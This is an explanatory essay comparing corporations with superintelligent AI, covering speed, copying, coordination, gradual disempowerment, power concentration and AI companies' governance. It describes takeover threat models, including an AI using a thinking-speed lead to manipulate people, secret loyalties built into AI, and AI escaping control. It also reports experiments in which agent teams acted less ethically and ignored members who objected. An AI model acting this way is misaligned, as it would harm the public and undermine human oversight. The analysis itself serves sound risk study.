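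That second problem limits a corporation no matter whom it hires. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator thought was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. A company of human players would probably have rejected the move even if one of them had suggested it.

Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are "usually strategically dumber than their smartest employee". He offers no data for this, and hindsight makes it look truer than it is, since people remember the one employee who turned out to be right. As an example, he says very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. These markets can produce good forecasts, but he suspects they embarrass overconfident managers.

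He adds that a company can't do much to improve its basic reasoning, because that happens in its employees' brains. It can train or reorganise them, but he thinks such efforts often just produce bureaucracy. Software could in principle rewrite its own methods of thinking, then use the better version to find further improvements. Grace replies that such a loop need not be fast, since people have long used technology to improve technology without an explosion.

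### Speed, numbers and quality

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways a mind could far exceed ours. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, uses them to assess corporations.

- *Speed superintelligence* does what a person can do, but much faster. Companies don't have it. However many programmers a company hires, they will never write an operating system in one minute.
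- *Collective superintelligence* comes from many smaller minds working together. Companies come closest to this. A phone maker's teams can work on all the components of a new handset in parallel, and a coffee chain can serve customers in thousands of shops at the same moment. Bostrom reserves the term for groups much more capable than any that exist today.
- *Quality superintelligence* can have thoughts that people in practice can't. AISafety.info doubts that ten thousand average physicists working together could have discovered general relativity, as Einstein did.

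The Einstein example is a guess, and a reader of the AISafety.info article objected that people might together do the work of one greater mind if they organised themselves cleverly enough. Brains give this idea some support, because a brain can understand things that none of its neurons can. But people in a company communicate by talking and writing, which is extremely slow compared with communication between parts of a brain. *Superintelligence 5*, Grace's 2014 summary of Bostrom's chapter, reports his estimate that computer components can communicate about two million times faster than neurons.

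Companies can still seem fast because they get so much done in a day. Miles explains this by comparing sending a large file over an old telephone connection with posting it on a disk. The disk may carry more data per hour overall, but nothing arrives for days. A company likewise produces a huge amount of work but reacts slowly. Grace's summary describes someone stealing chewing gum from the American chain Target. An employee may try to stop the thief, but no faster than any other person would. If Target is cleverer than a lone shopkeeper, it is because its managers spent months beforehand working out procedures. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control companies at all.

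Bostrom also argues that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually create the others. A company that lacks the speed and quality of a superintelligent machine could therefore still build one, and several companies are trying to.

### Rivals of equal intelligence

Companies compete with other companies of the same size, answer to larger governments, and need customers and suppliers. The people in all these groups think roughly as fast and as well as a company's own staff. Managers also personally face much of the pressure on a company. Yudkowsky imagines a company that would gain from murdering a rival's chief executive. The people who arranged the murder would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to shareholders.

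Yudkowsky compares corporations with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn everything it can reach into paperclips. Even tobacco companies employ people who would object to being turned into paperclips, but the AI would contain no such people. He can imagine a board of directors somehow manoeuvring itself into destroying everyone, including its own members, but he doesn't think companies normally behave like that. The AI could also run many copies of itself, all with the same goal. And it could expand a single mind, whereas a company has to hire more people, who then need to explain things to each other.

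A small lead could be decisive for such a machine. Suppose the most advanced AI project is two months ahead of the next, and its AI begins to think a thousand times as fast as a person. Before the rival catches up, the AI has

60 days × 1,000 = 60,000 days, or about 164 years,

in which to think. Yudkowsky suggests that it might use that time to design new organisms or learn to manipulate people, and so overcome the lack of an army or a fortune. It would then have no need to bargain with anyone. He concludes that people who say "corporations are the real danger" are changing the subject, unless they have first shown that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely.

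Much of this comparison is hypothetical, because nobody has built a superintelligent AI. Grace doubts that intelligence alone would give it so much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an ordinary American can order drinks from overseas because of what millions of other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, worked on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would need access to society's knowledge, factories and money, and people could refuse to give it some of these.

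Grace's objection is strong if the AI is a single machine slightly smarter than a person, but much weaker if it is millions of copies that can work together. She herself guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating.

### Could a company keep growing more capable?

Soon after Grace's post, the AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that companies have no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. Even Amazon employs only about one in 5,500 people worldwide, and a company's staff only partly agree about what they want and are hard to coordinate. AI systems don't face the same limits, so Jenner and Treutlein expect people to keep building more capable ones until some could overpower humanity. Competition would encourage this, since a political party whose opponents use AI to win elections would need a better AI.

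They added in a footnote that economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long term even without AI, but that this seems to happen far more slowly. This is close to Grace's suggestion that companies might be taking over slowly.

One reader objected that the amount of power needed to take over keeps rising too. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and an even smaller modern force could probably defeat it. But a single soldier today can't take over even a small city, because other people also have modern weapons. Similarly, the reader argued, people might use AI to keep other AI under control. One of the two authors answered that AI will probably improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it, and that people might still own everything on paper but find it increasingly hard to get what they want. The reader replied that people already deal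 with cleverer entities, such as large companies and states, and are still much better off than in the Stone Age, even though these entities sometimes trick them.

An optimistic view of life with companies is fair so far, but companies have had to offer people something in return because they need them as workers and customers. That optimism would carry over to AI only if AI also continued to need people.

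The forecaster Ege Erdil, who was less worried about AI than Grace but found her arguments unconvincing, thought the most important difference was coordination. He argued that companies are so badly coordinated that they don't really maximise profit, whereas two AIs with different goals could settle their differences by building a third that pursued a weighted mixture of both. Ronny Fernandez, who was debating him, doubted that this would be easy, because if the AIs were huge neural networks that didn't understand their own workings, neither could prove to the other that the new AI would pursue the agreed mixture. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a forum copy of Grace's post, argued that large corporate conspiracies tend to leak, whereas an AI would have no trouble conspiring with itself.

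### Does it take superintelligence?

Yudkowsky's list of mental limits doesn't show that human organisations are safe. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, another reply to Grace, points out that governments, a stronger test case than corporations, have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them. A government needn't be cleverer than its best adviser to order a nuclear attack. Its intelligence matters less here than the wishes of the people who would have to carry out the order and would probably die in the resulting war. On a Soviet submarine in 1962, one officer's judgement may have been enough to prevent a launch.

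Companies have also had centuries in which to gather power. *Keep the Future Human* observes that they already do much of what AI researchers fear from machines. They gain political influence to weaken regulation, keep secrets to avoid outside control, and undermine science that shows their products are harmful. Tobacco companies did all three. But having centuries to act may not make up for slow thinking, since a mind that worked 1,200 times as fast as a person could do four centuries' worth of thinking in four months.

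But other people also had those centuries to respond. Parliament was learning how to control the East India Company while the company was building its empire. A fast AI would be different because other people's reactions would not speed up to match it. Scientists needed decades to measure the damage from leaded petrol, and governments needed decades more to ban it. If something could do irreversible damage in four months, people would not have time to measure the damage or ban the cause.

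### What AI systems in 2026 can already do

Four differences best explain why people have survived companies with bad goals. Companies can't act without human labour, and the people who supply it need food, air and a future for their children. Companies also can't think faster than their staff or copy their best employee. An AI without these limits could be more dangerous than any company, even if it were no wiser than a good general. Speed, copying and independence from human labour are matters of degree, and current AI systems are much further along in speed and copying than in independence from human labour.

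The clearest recent evidence of AI's speed comes from mathematics. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check line by line. Mathematicians had expected this to take years, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of copies of Claude finished it in 11 days, proving 30,300 theorems and writing 13 million lines of code. If there were fifty copies, each averaged about 16 lines a minute, day and night. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician who already held a five-year grant for the same work said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

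His remark fits Yudkowsky's distinction between work that can be split up and work that can't. A long proof breaks up into thousands of smaller theorems, and a computer can check each one. Boeing beats a single engineer at this kind of task, and AI copies working together can now do it far faster than people can. The project doesn't show whether the copies could act as one larger mind.

Several experiments suggest that copies and teams of AI models have some of the same coordination problems as companies. *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar pattern with agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves. The first extra agents improve efficiency, but as more are added, coordination takes more work and the benefits shrink. In *Towards a Science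 of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams did 9.2% better than a single agent at navigating websites, where they could explore in parallel. On planning tasks, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams and single agents had the same total amount of computation, so the teams had to use part of theirs to communicate. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) also concludes that teams help on some tasks and hurt on others.

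AI teams can also be duller than their best member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put different AI models into teams of four, let them discuss problems for four rounds and took a majority vote. They measured the shortfall as

(*best member's score* − *team's score*) ÷ *best member's score*.

On five sets of test questions, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% lower than their best model would have alone. For example, if the best model would get 80% of the answers right and the team gets 60%, the shortfall is 25%. Teams still fell short when told which member was the expert, because they kept looking for a compromise. Larger teams did worse. Earlier research cited by Pappu and colleagues found that human teams usually match their best member on such tasks once they know who it is. Because the teams of models tended to compromise, a member instructed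 to sabotage the team did little damage.

These results count against the idea that AI teams already cooperate perfectly, but they don't show a lasting limit. The Fermat project came later than most of the models in these experiments. AI developers also routinely improve one worker and then replace every copy with the better version, which a company can never do with its employees.

AI in 2026 still resembles a company most in its dependence on people. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes an arrangement in which people set the strategy and Claude carries out the work. People also build the data centres, supply the electricity and replace broken machines. If everybody refused to cooperate, today's AI systems would stop running, just as Amazon would stop delivering. This protection weakens as AI needs less human work, and it weakens in the same way when a company replaces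 its staff with AI.

No AI system, however limited, needs food or air. Developers try to make up for this by training models to refuse harmful requests. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in groups. They gave the same business tasks to a single AI model and to a team of copies in different roles. Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs based on real cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In another, the AI had to choose treatments for hospital patients at low cost without missing cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

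With Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, the teams were better at business and less ethical than single models. On the consulting jobs, the teams scored 0.48 lower for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the principles Anthropic trains its models to follow. Single models refused more often, but that accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

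The failures would be familiar to anyone who has read about DuPont. Managers split the job into narrow parts, and an agent that was only preparing a financial forecast didn't consider who might get hurt. Some agents objected by email, but the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the consulting jobs (from 0.48 to 0.05) and in the hospital. It stayed the same in a task about recommending news articles, where false stories attracted more readers. Shen and colleagues found no general gap in two models from OpenAI, though one scored poorly for ethics even when working alone, and the other followed instructions too poorly for its teams to work properly. So training can make a group of AIs behave much better, but nobody can yet assume that it will. A chemical company's staff want clean tap water at home without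 any training, although at DuPont even that didn't stop the pollution.

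## What the claim means for the focus on AI

Writers who agree that corporations do great harm disagree about how much attention AI deserves. Some think fear of AI helps companies by drawing attention away from the harm they already do. Others see AI as a separate danger, larger than any that companies pose. And some fear AI largely because it could free companies and governments from the people who now restrain them.

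### Does fear of AI protect companies?

In 2017, Chiang was already more worried about big technology companies than about superintelligence. Similar complaints became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks and disinformation, though it could not rule out a catastrophe.

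The best argument for this view concerns AI companies' motives. In 2023 the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to an article in The Wire Science, one reason for such warnings is that warning about a hypothetical threat costs AI companies much less than repairing the harm their products do now. The tobacco industry's voluntary codes were also a cheap way to look responsible.

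However, a convenient warning can still be true. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas AI companies say that theirs might kill everyone, a claim that invites regulation. Many of the first people to give the warning, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, had no AI product to sell. The argument also assumes that attention is scarce, so that time spent on AI reduces the time spent on corporate misconduct.

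### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, participants also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

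The doomsday headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment this concern rose by 0.18 points. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

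One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many is likely to produce some apparent effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (a *p*-value of 0.051 against 0.05). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop.

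The experiments measured what people thought immediately after reading five headlines. They couldn't show the effect of years of news coverage, or whether a parliament that holds hearings on superintelligence holds fewer on pollution. They also compared AI's future harms with its present ones, so they didn't test whether fear of AI makes people forget about oil or tobacco companies. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

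Extinction may not attract enough public attention to crowd out many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that the public cares more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The distraction argument is therefore weak as a claim about ordinary people. It could still be right about governments and charities, which have fixed budgets, but showing this would require records of how they spend their money and time.

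### Is AI the larger danger?

People who treat AI as a separate and larger danger rely partly on the differences between companies and a superintelligent machine, above all that the machine would not need human workers. They also point to estimates of how likely each kind of catastrophe is. Ord published the best-known set in 2020, and EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord* lists them. Two years later, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected similar estimates from experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers, and from "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the results.

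| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | Experts, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered disease | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |
| All causes | 16.7% | 6% | 1% |

Ord's figures are higher partly because he also counts permanent collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The columns don't add up to their totals because the table leaves out some causes and the tournament's figures are medians.

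AI ranks first in all three columns, but the order depends on what counts as a disaster. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons 4% and AI about 2%. They evidently thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI one, but less likely to kill everyone.

The table has no row for corporations because forecasters sort catastrophes by what would kill people, not by who would be responsible. A reckless company could contribute to every row. Removing AI from Ord's total leaves about 6.7%. Half of that is engineered disease, and most of the rest is unforeseen dangers and a mixed group that includes dystopias. If Ord's numbers are right, human action poses a serious existential risk even without AI, but most of that risk does not come from any company's present business.

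### How much the numbers are worth

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they show only "the right order of magnitude". In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he judged that the risk from climate change was falling and the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method can determine the chance that AI will destroy humanity.

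Small changes in wording can also change the estimates greatly. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought this mattered less for the experts and superforecasters, who were more used to such questions, but nobody had tested them on it. The experts also weren't a neutral sample, since about 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

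The tournament's first results show that both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looked at four tests of AI, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. But forecasters who did better on short-term questions of all kinds were no more or less worried about extinction than the others, so accuracy so far gives little reason to trust either side's forecasts for the end of the century.

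The gap has widened since then. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, and had predicted that it would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In late 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers had predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and their median date was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

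Forecasters haven't always been so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd also says most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP so far.

An AI that improves faster than expected isn't necessarily more likely to kill people. But forecasters themselves connect the two. Between May and June 2026, a panel of experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. "Slowly" means that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapidly" that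 it can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress and these are the only two possibilities, then

*risk from AI* = *p* × 10% + (1 − *p*) × 2%.

Someone who raises *p* from 25% to 75% after reading Todd's figures should therefore raise their estimate of the risk from 4% to 8%.

The same experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% if AI progress is rapid, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. If progress is slow, AI's part is 2%, which they estimated to be about 30% of the total, so other causes again account for roughly 5%. The risk from other causes is about the same in both cases, but it is larger than the risk from AI only in the slow one. However, all these figures are for global catastrophes, most of which humanity would survive.

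Other recent surveys are harder to use. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* asked 59 people at a meeting in February 2026 for the chance that humans will die out or permanently lose power before 2100. The median answer was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and people who thought the risk was tiny are unlikely to have chosen a career in AI safety. One respondent doubted whether most people control how they spend their time "even today", which is close to what critics of corporations argue.

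IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that in June 2026 a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic. The panel defined a catastrophe as anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and the car industry causes harm on that scale every year.

### When institutions no longer need people

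AI could also endanger humanity by making existing institutions worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) made an early version of this argument, describing how AI far short of superintelligence could increase the risk from other sources. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues went further, arguing that ordinary competition between companies and between states could end human control without any AI rebelling.

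Kulveit and colleagues ask why companies and governments serve people reasonably well at present. One reason is that people can vote, strike, or stop buying a product. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more, which is that institutions can't function without people. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. A company needs staff to make its products and customers who earn enough to buy them. A government needs taxes, soldiers and officials, so it has a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to obey.

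AI could remove these reasons one at a time:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. Any company that refuses loses business to its rivals.
2. Wages fall as a share of the economy, so people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. They can also use AI in place of police officers, soldiers and clerks.
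4. The companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and purchases. If a tenth of the population refuses to pay, the government loses 9% of its revenue. If AI companies later pay 80% of all taxes and people pay only 20%, the same refusal costs it 2%. Strikes and mutinies would become less effective in the same way. This would be easy to miss at first, because the economy could be growing fast and people could be richer than ever. Kulveit and colleagues fear that machines might eventually outbid people for land and energy, until people could no longer afford what they need to live.

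Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed the AI companies to give everybody an income, people would become dependent on a state that no longer needed them. They add that teaching each AI to do what its owner wants won't solve the problem, because the owners are under pressure to replace people. In their view, "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

Their best historical evidence comes from countries that live on oil revenue rather than taxes, which tend to give their citizens less say. But Norway stayed a democracy after becoming rich from oil, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Retired people are another counterexample, because they do little paid work but still get pensions and healthcare. They can vote, and younger people care about them and expect to grow old themselves. If voters act before they lose their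 influence, they might be able to protect everyone's income in a similar way.

The need for labour hasn't always protected people. Leopold II needed Congolese workers to collect rubber, so he took their families hostage. Slave owners depended on other people's work too. Dependence gives workers power only if they can refuse to work, and it took uprisings and acts of Parliament to turn that power into freedom. Still, even the worst of these oppressors had a reason to keep most of their workers alive, and an institution that ran on AI would not have that reason.

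For corporations, the argument affects two of the four steps to an existential catastrophe. In the past, people corrected harmful institutions partly by withholding money and work, and the institutions could not last forever because they needed new generations of loyal staff. AI could weaken this correction and make the damage permanent, even if companies' goals got no worse. On this view, critics of corporate power are right about the danger but underestimate what AI would add to it.

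### Taking power with fewer accomplices

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that nobody plans. In her 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, Rose Hadshar considers how a few people might use AI to take power on purpose. She notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Leaders of such projects have to persuade huge numbers of people that the work is at least acceptable, and any of those people might refuse or talk to a journalist. A group with enough AI workers could attempt something just as large while needing almost nobody else's cooperation.

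She describes three routes to power. The most direct is to seize an institution from within. A head of government might order AI-controlled weapons that obey the leader instead of the law, or a developer might give its AI a secret loyalty that remains in place in every army and ministry that uses it. The second route is for a company to become so rich that governments have to do what it wants. Hadshar notes that the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour. If one company replaced enough workers to collect a tenth of that, its revenue would be $5 trillion, about seven times Amazon's sales in 2025. The third route is to confuse everyone else, for example with AI advisers that subtly favour the company that built them.

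In her fictional example, an American company invents an AI that can do AI research, and the government puts it on a council that oversees all such work. A few years later, AI companies provide most of the government's tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger, but the council's own AI forecasts that the economy will collapse, and the president gives up without anyone having to stage a coup.

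Each of these routes could fail. Rival developers might keep up with the leader, and people who now have power would fight to keep it. An ambitious general might hesitate to stage a coup with an AI that could turn on them. Hadshar also concedes that concentrated power might reduce some dangers, because a single AI developer would have no rival to race against and a single ruler would have no other great power to fight. She still thinks extreme concentration is likely enough to be very worrying, but she gives no overall probability.

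The 2026 panel gives a rough idea of the danger to democracy. The median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Permanent rule over the whole world is a much more extreme outcome, and Clare put its probability at about 0.3%, with AI included.

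Few people work on the problem. Hadshar knew of a few dozen in 2025, and of only one public round of grants for it, worth $4 million. Of the 59 people in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to take over. A commenter objected that the organisers had recommended several essays arguing for this beforehand. The organisers replied that many participants had probably answered before reading them. The survey is weak evidence of what experts in general think, but it shows that many people who worry about AI also worry about the humans who control it.

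### AI companies as corporations

AI developers are an obvious test of fears about corporate power, because they sell the technology that could remove the usual limits on that power. They are growing extremely fast but are still small compared with the world economy. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, according to Todd. That is less than 0.1% of world output, while Amazon's sales equal about 0.6%. In September, Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was about $65 billion. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of unusually fast progress, the leading company had only $38 billion by then.

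Their stated aims are much larger than their present size. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines its goal as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company says it wants to ensure that such systems benefit everybody. If it builds them, it will create the conditions that worry Kulveit and colleagues, even if it keeps its promise not to harm anyone.

The companies need a lot of money to get there. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the following eight years, mostly for computing. A company with commitments this large has a strong reason to release products quickly and to oppose rules that would delay them. But debts can also make a company easier to control, as happened to the East India Company, which lost its independence after it had to ask Parliament for a loan.

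Both OpenAI and Anthropic answer that they are not ordinary companies. Each is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people the company affects and a public purpose named in its charter. Lent proposed a similar remedy for corporations in general. A non-profit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. Anthropic set up a trust that can elect most of the company's board and whose members own no shares in the company. Anthropic also argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders.

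These structures allow directors to put safety before profit but do little to force them to. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. People harmed by a company, as DuPont's neighbours were, could not use this law. Every developer can also make Anthropic's argument about leadership against its rivals, so developers can use it to justify a race that all of them consider dangerous.

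Governments have shown that they can still intervene. OpenAI needed the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware and California to reorganise in 2025, and as part of the deal it confirmed that a safety committee could stop the release of a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had earlier chosen to hold back a Mythos model because of its dangerous abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters took this decision as a sign that official restrictions would soon follow, while others thought such restraint would make governments feel less need to act. The tobacco industry's voluntary codes are a reason to fear that governments will feel less need to act, although an unreleased model can't harm the public in the meantime.

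### Choosing where to put more effort

Even if AI is the greatest danger, it doesn't follow that the next hour or dollar should go to it. That depends on the probability of each catastrophe and on how much of it the extra effort would remove. For an effort that affects more than one danger, the benefits add up:

*benefit* = (*chance of catastrophe A* × *share of it removed*) + (*chance of catastrophe B* × *share of it removed*).

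In an invented example, the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century is 5%, and the chance of one that companies and governments cause without AI is 0.5%. A charity can pay for one of three projects that cost the same. The table shows how much each would reduce the risk, in chances per million.

| Project | Reduction in AI risk | Reduction in other risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
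| Research on how to control AI | 50 (removes 0.1% of it) | 0 | 50 |
| Stricter safety law for chemical and biotechnology companies | 0 | 20 (removes 0.4% of it) | 20 |
| The same law, extended to AI developers | 40 (removes 0.08% of it) | 20 (removes 0.4% of it) | 60 |

In this example, the research is better than the narrow law because AI is ten times as dangerous. The broader law is better than both, even though it does less about AI than the research would. It might require companies to publish their safety tests and protect employees who report danger. Such rules could have exposed DuPont decades earlier and would also make it harder for an AI developer to hide a dangerous result.

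The ranking changes easily. If the law removed only 0.05% of the AI risk, its total would fall to 45 and the research would rank first. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were below 2%, even the narrow law would rank above the research. A superforecaster from 2022 and an AI safety leader from 2026 could therefore agree about how well each project works and still choose differently. The shares removed are also harder to estimate than they look, because they refer to the next project, not the average one. One more researcher may add much more to a field of a few dozen than to a field of thousands.

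How much the law could do about AI depends mainly on where the danger comes from. If AI is dangerous because companies rush to release it before their rivals do, curbing reckless companies would remove much of the risk. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent machine, even an honest and patient company could build one that escapes, and research would matter more. Both could be true, in which case legal curbs and research would help each other, since a company with time to do research also needs to know what to look for. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about AI's present and future harms.

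The calculation also leaves out harm that humanity would survive. Stricter control of cigarettes, for example, would save many lives whatever happens with AI. People who care about those lives can support it without showing that tobacco companies threaten civilisation.

Some measures against corporate power could make other dangers worse. Breaking up a leading AI company might create several that race each other. Close government control would make it harder for the company's executives to seize power but, as Hadshar points out, easier for officials. She suggests sharing the most capable AI widely where this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties such as Congress and auditors, so that nobody has much more powerful systems than everyone else.
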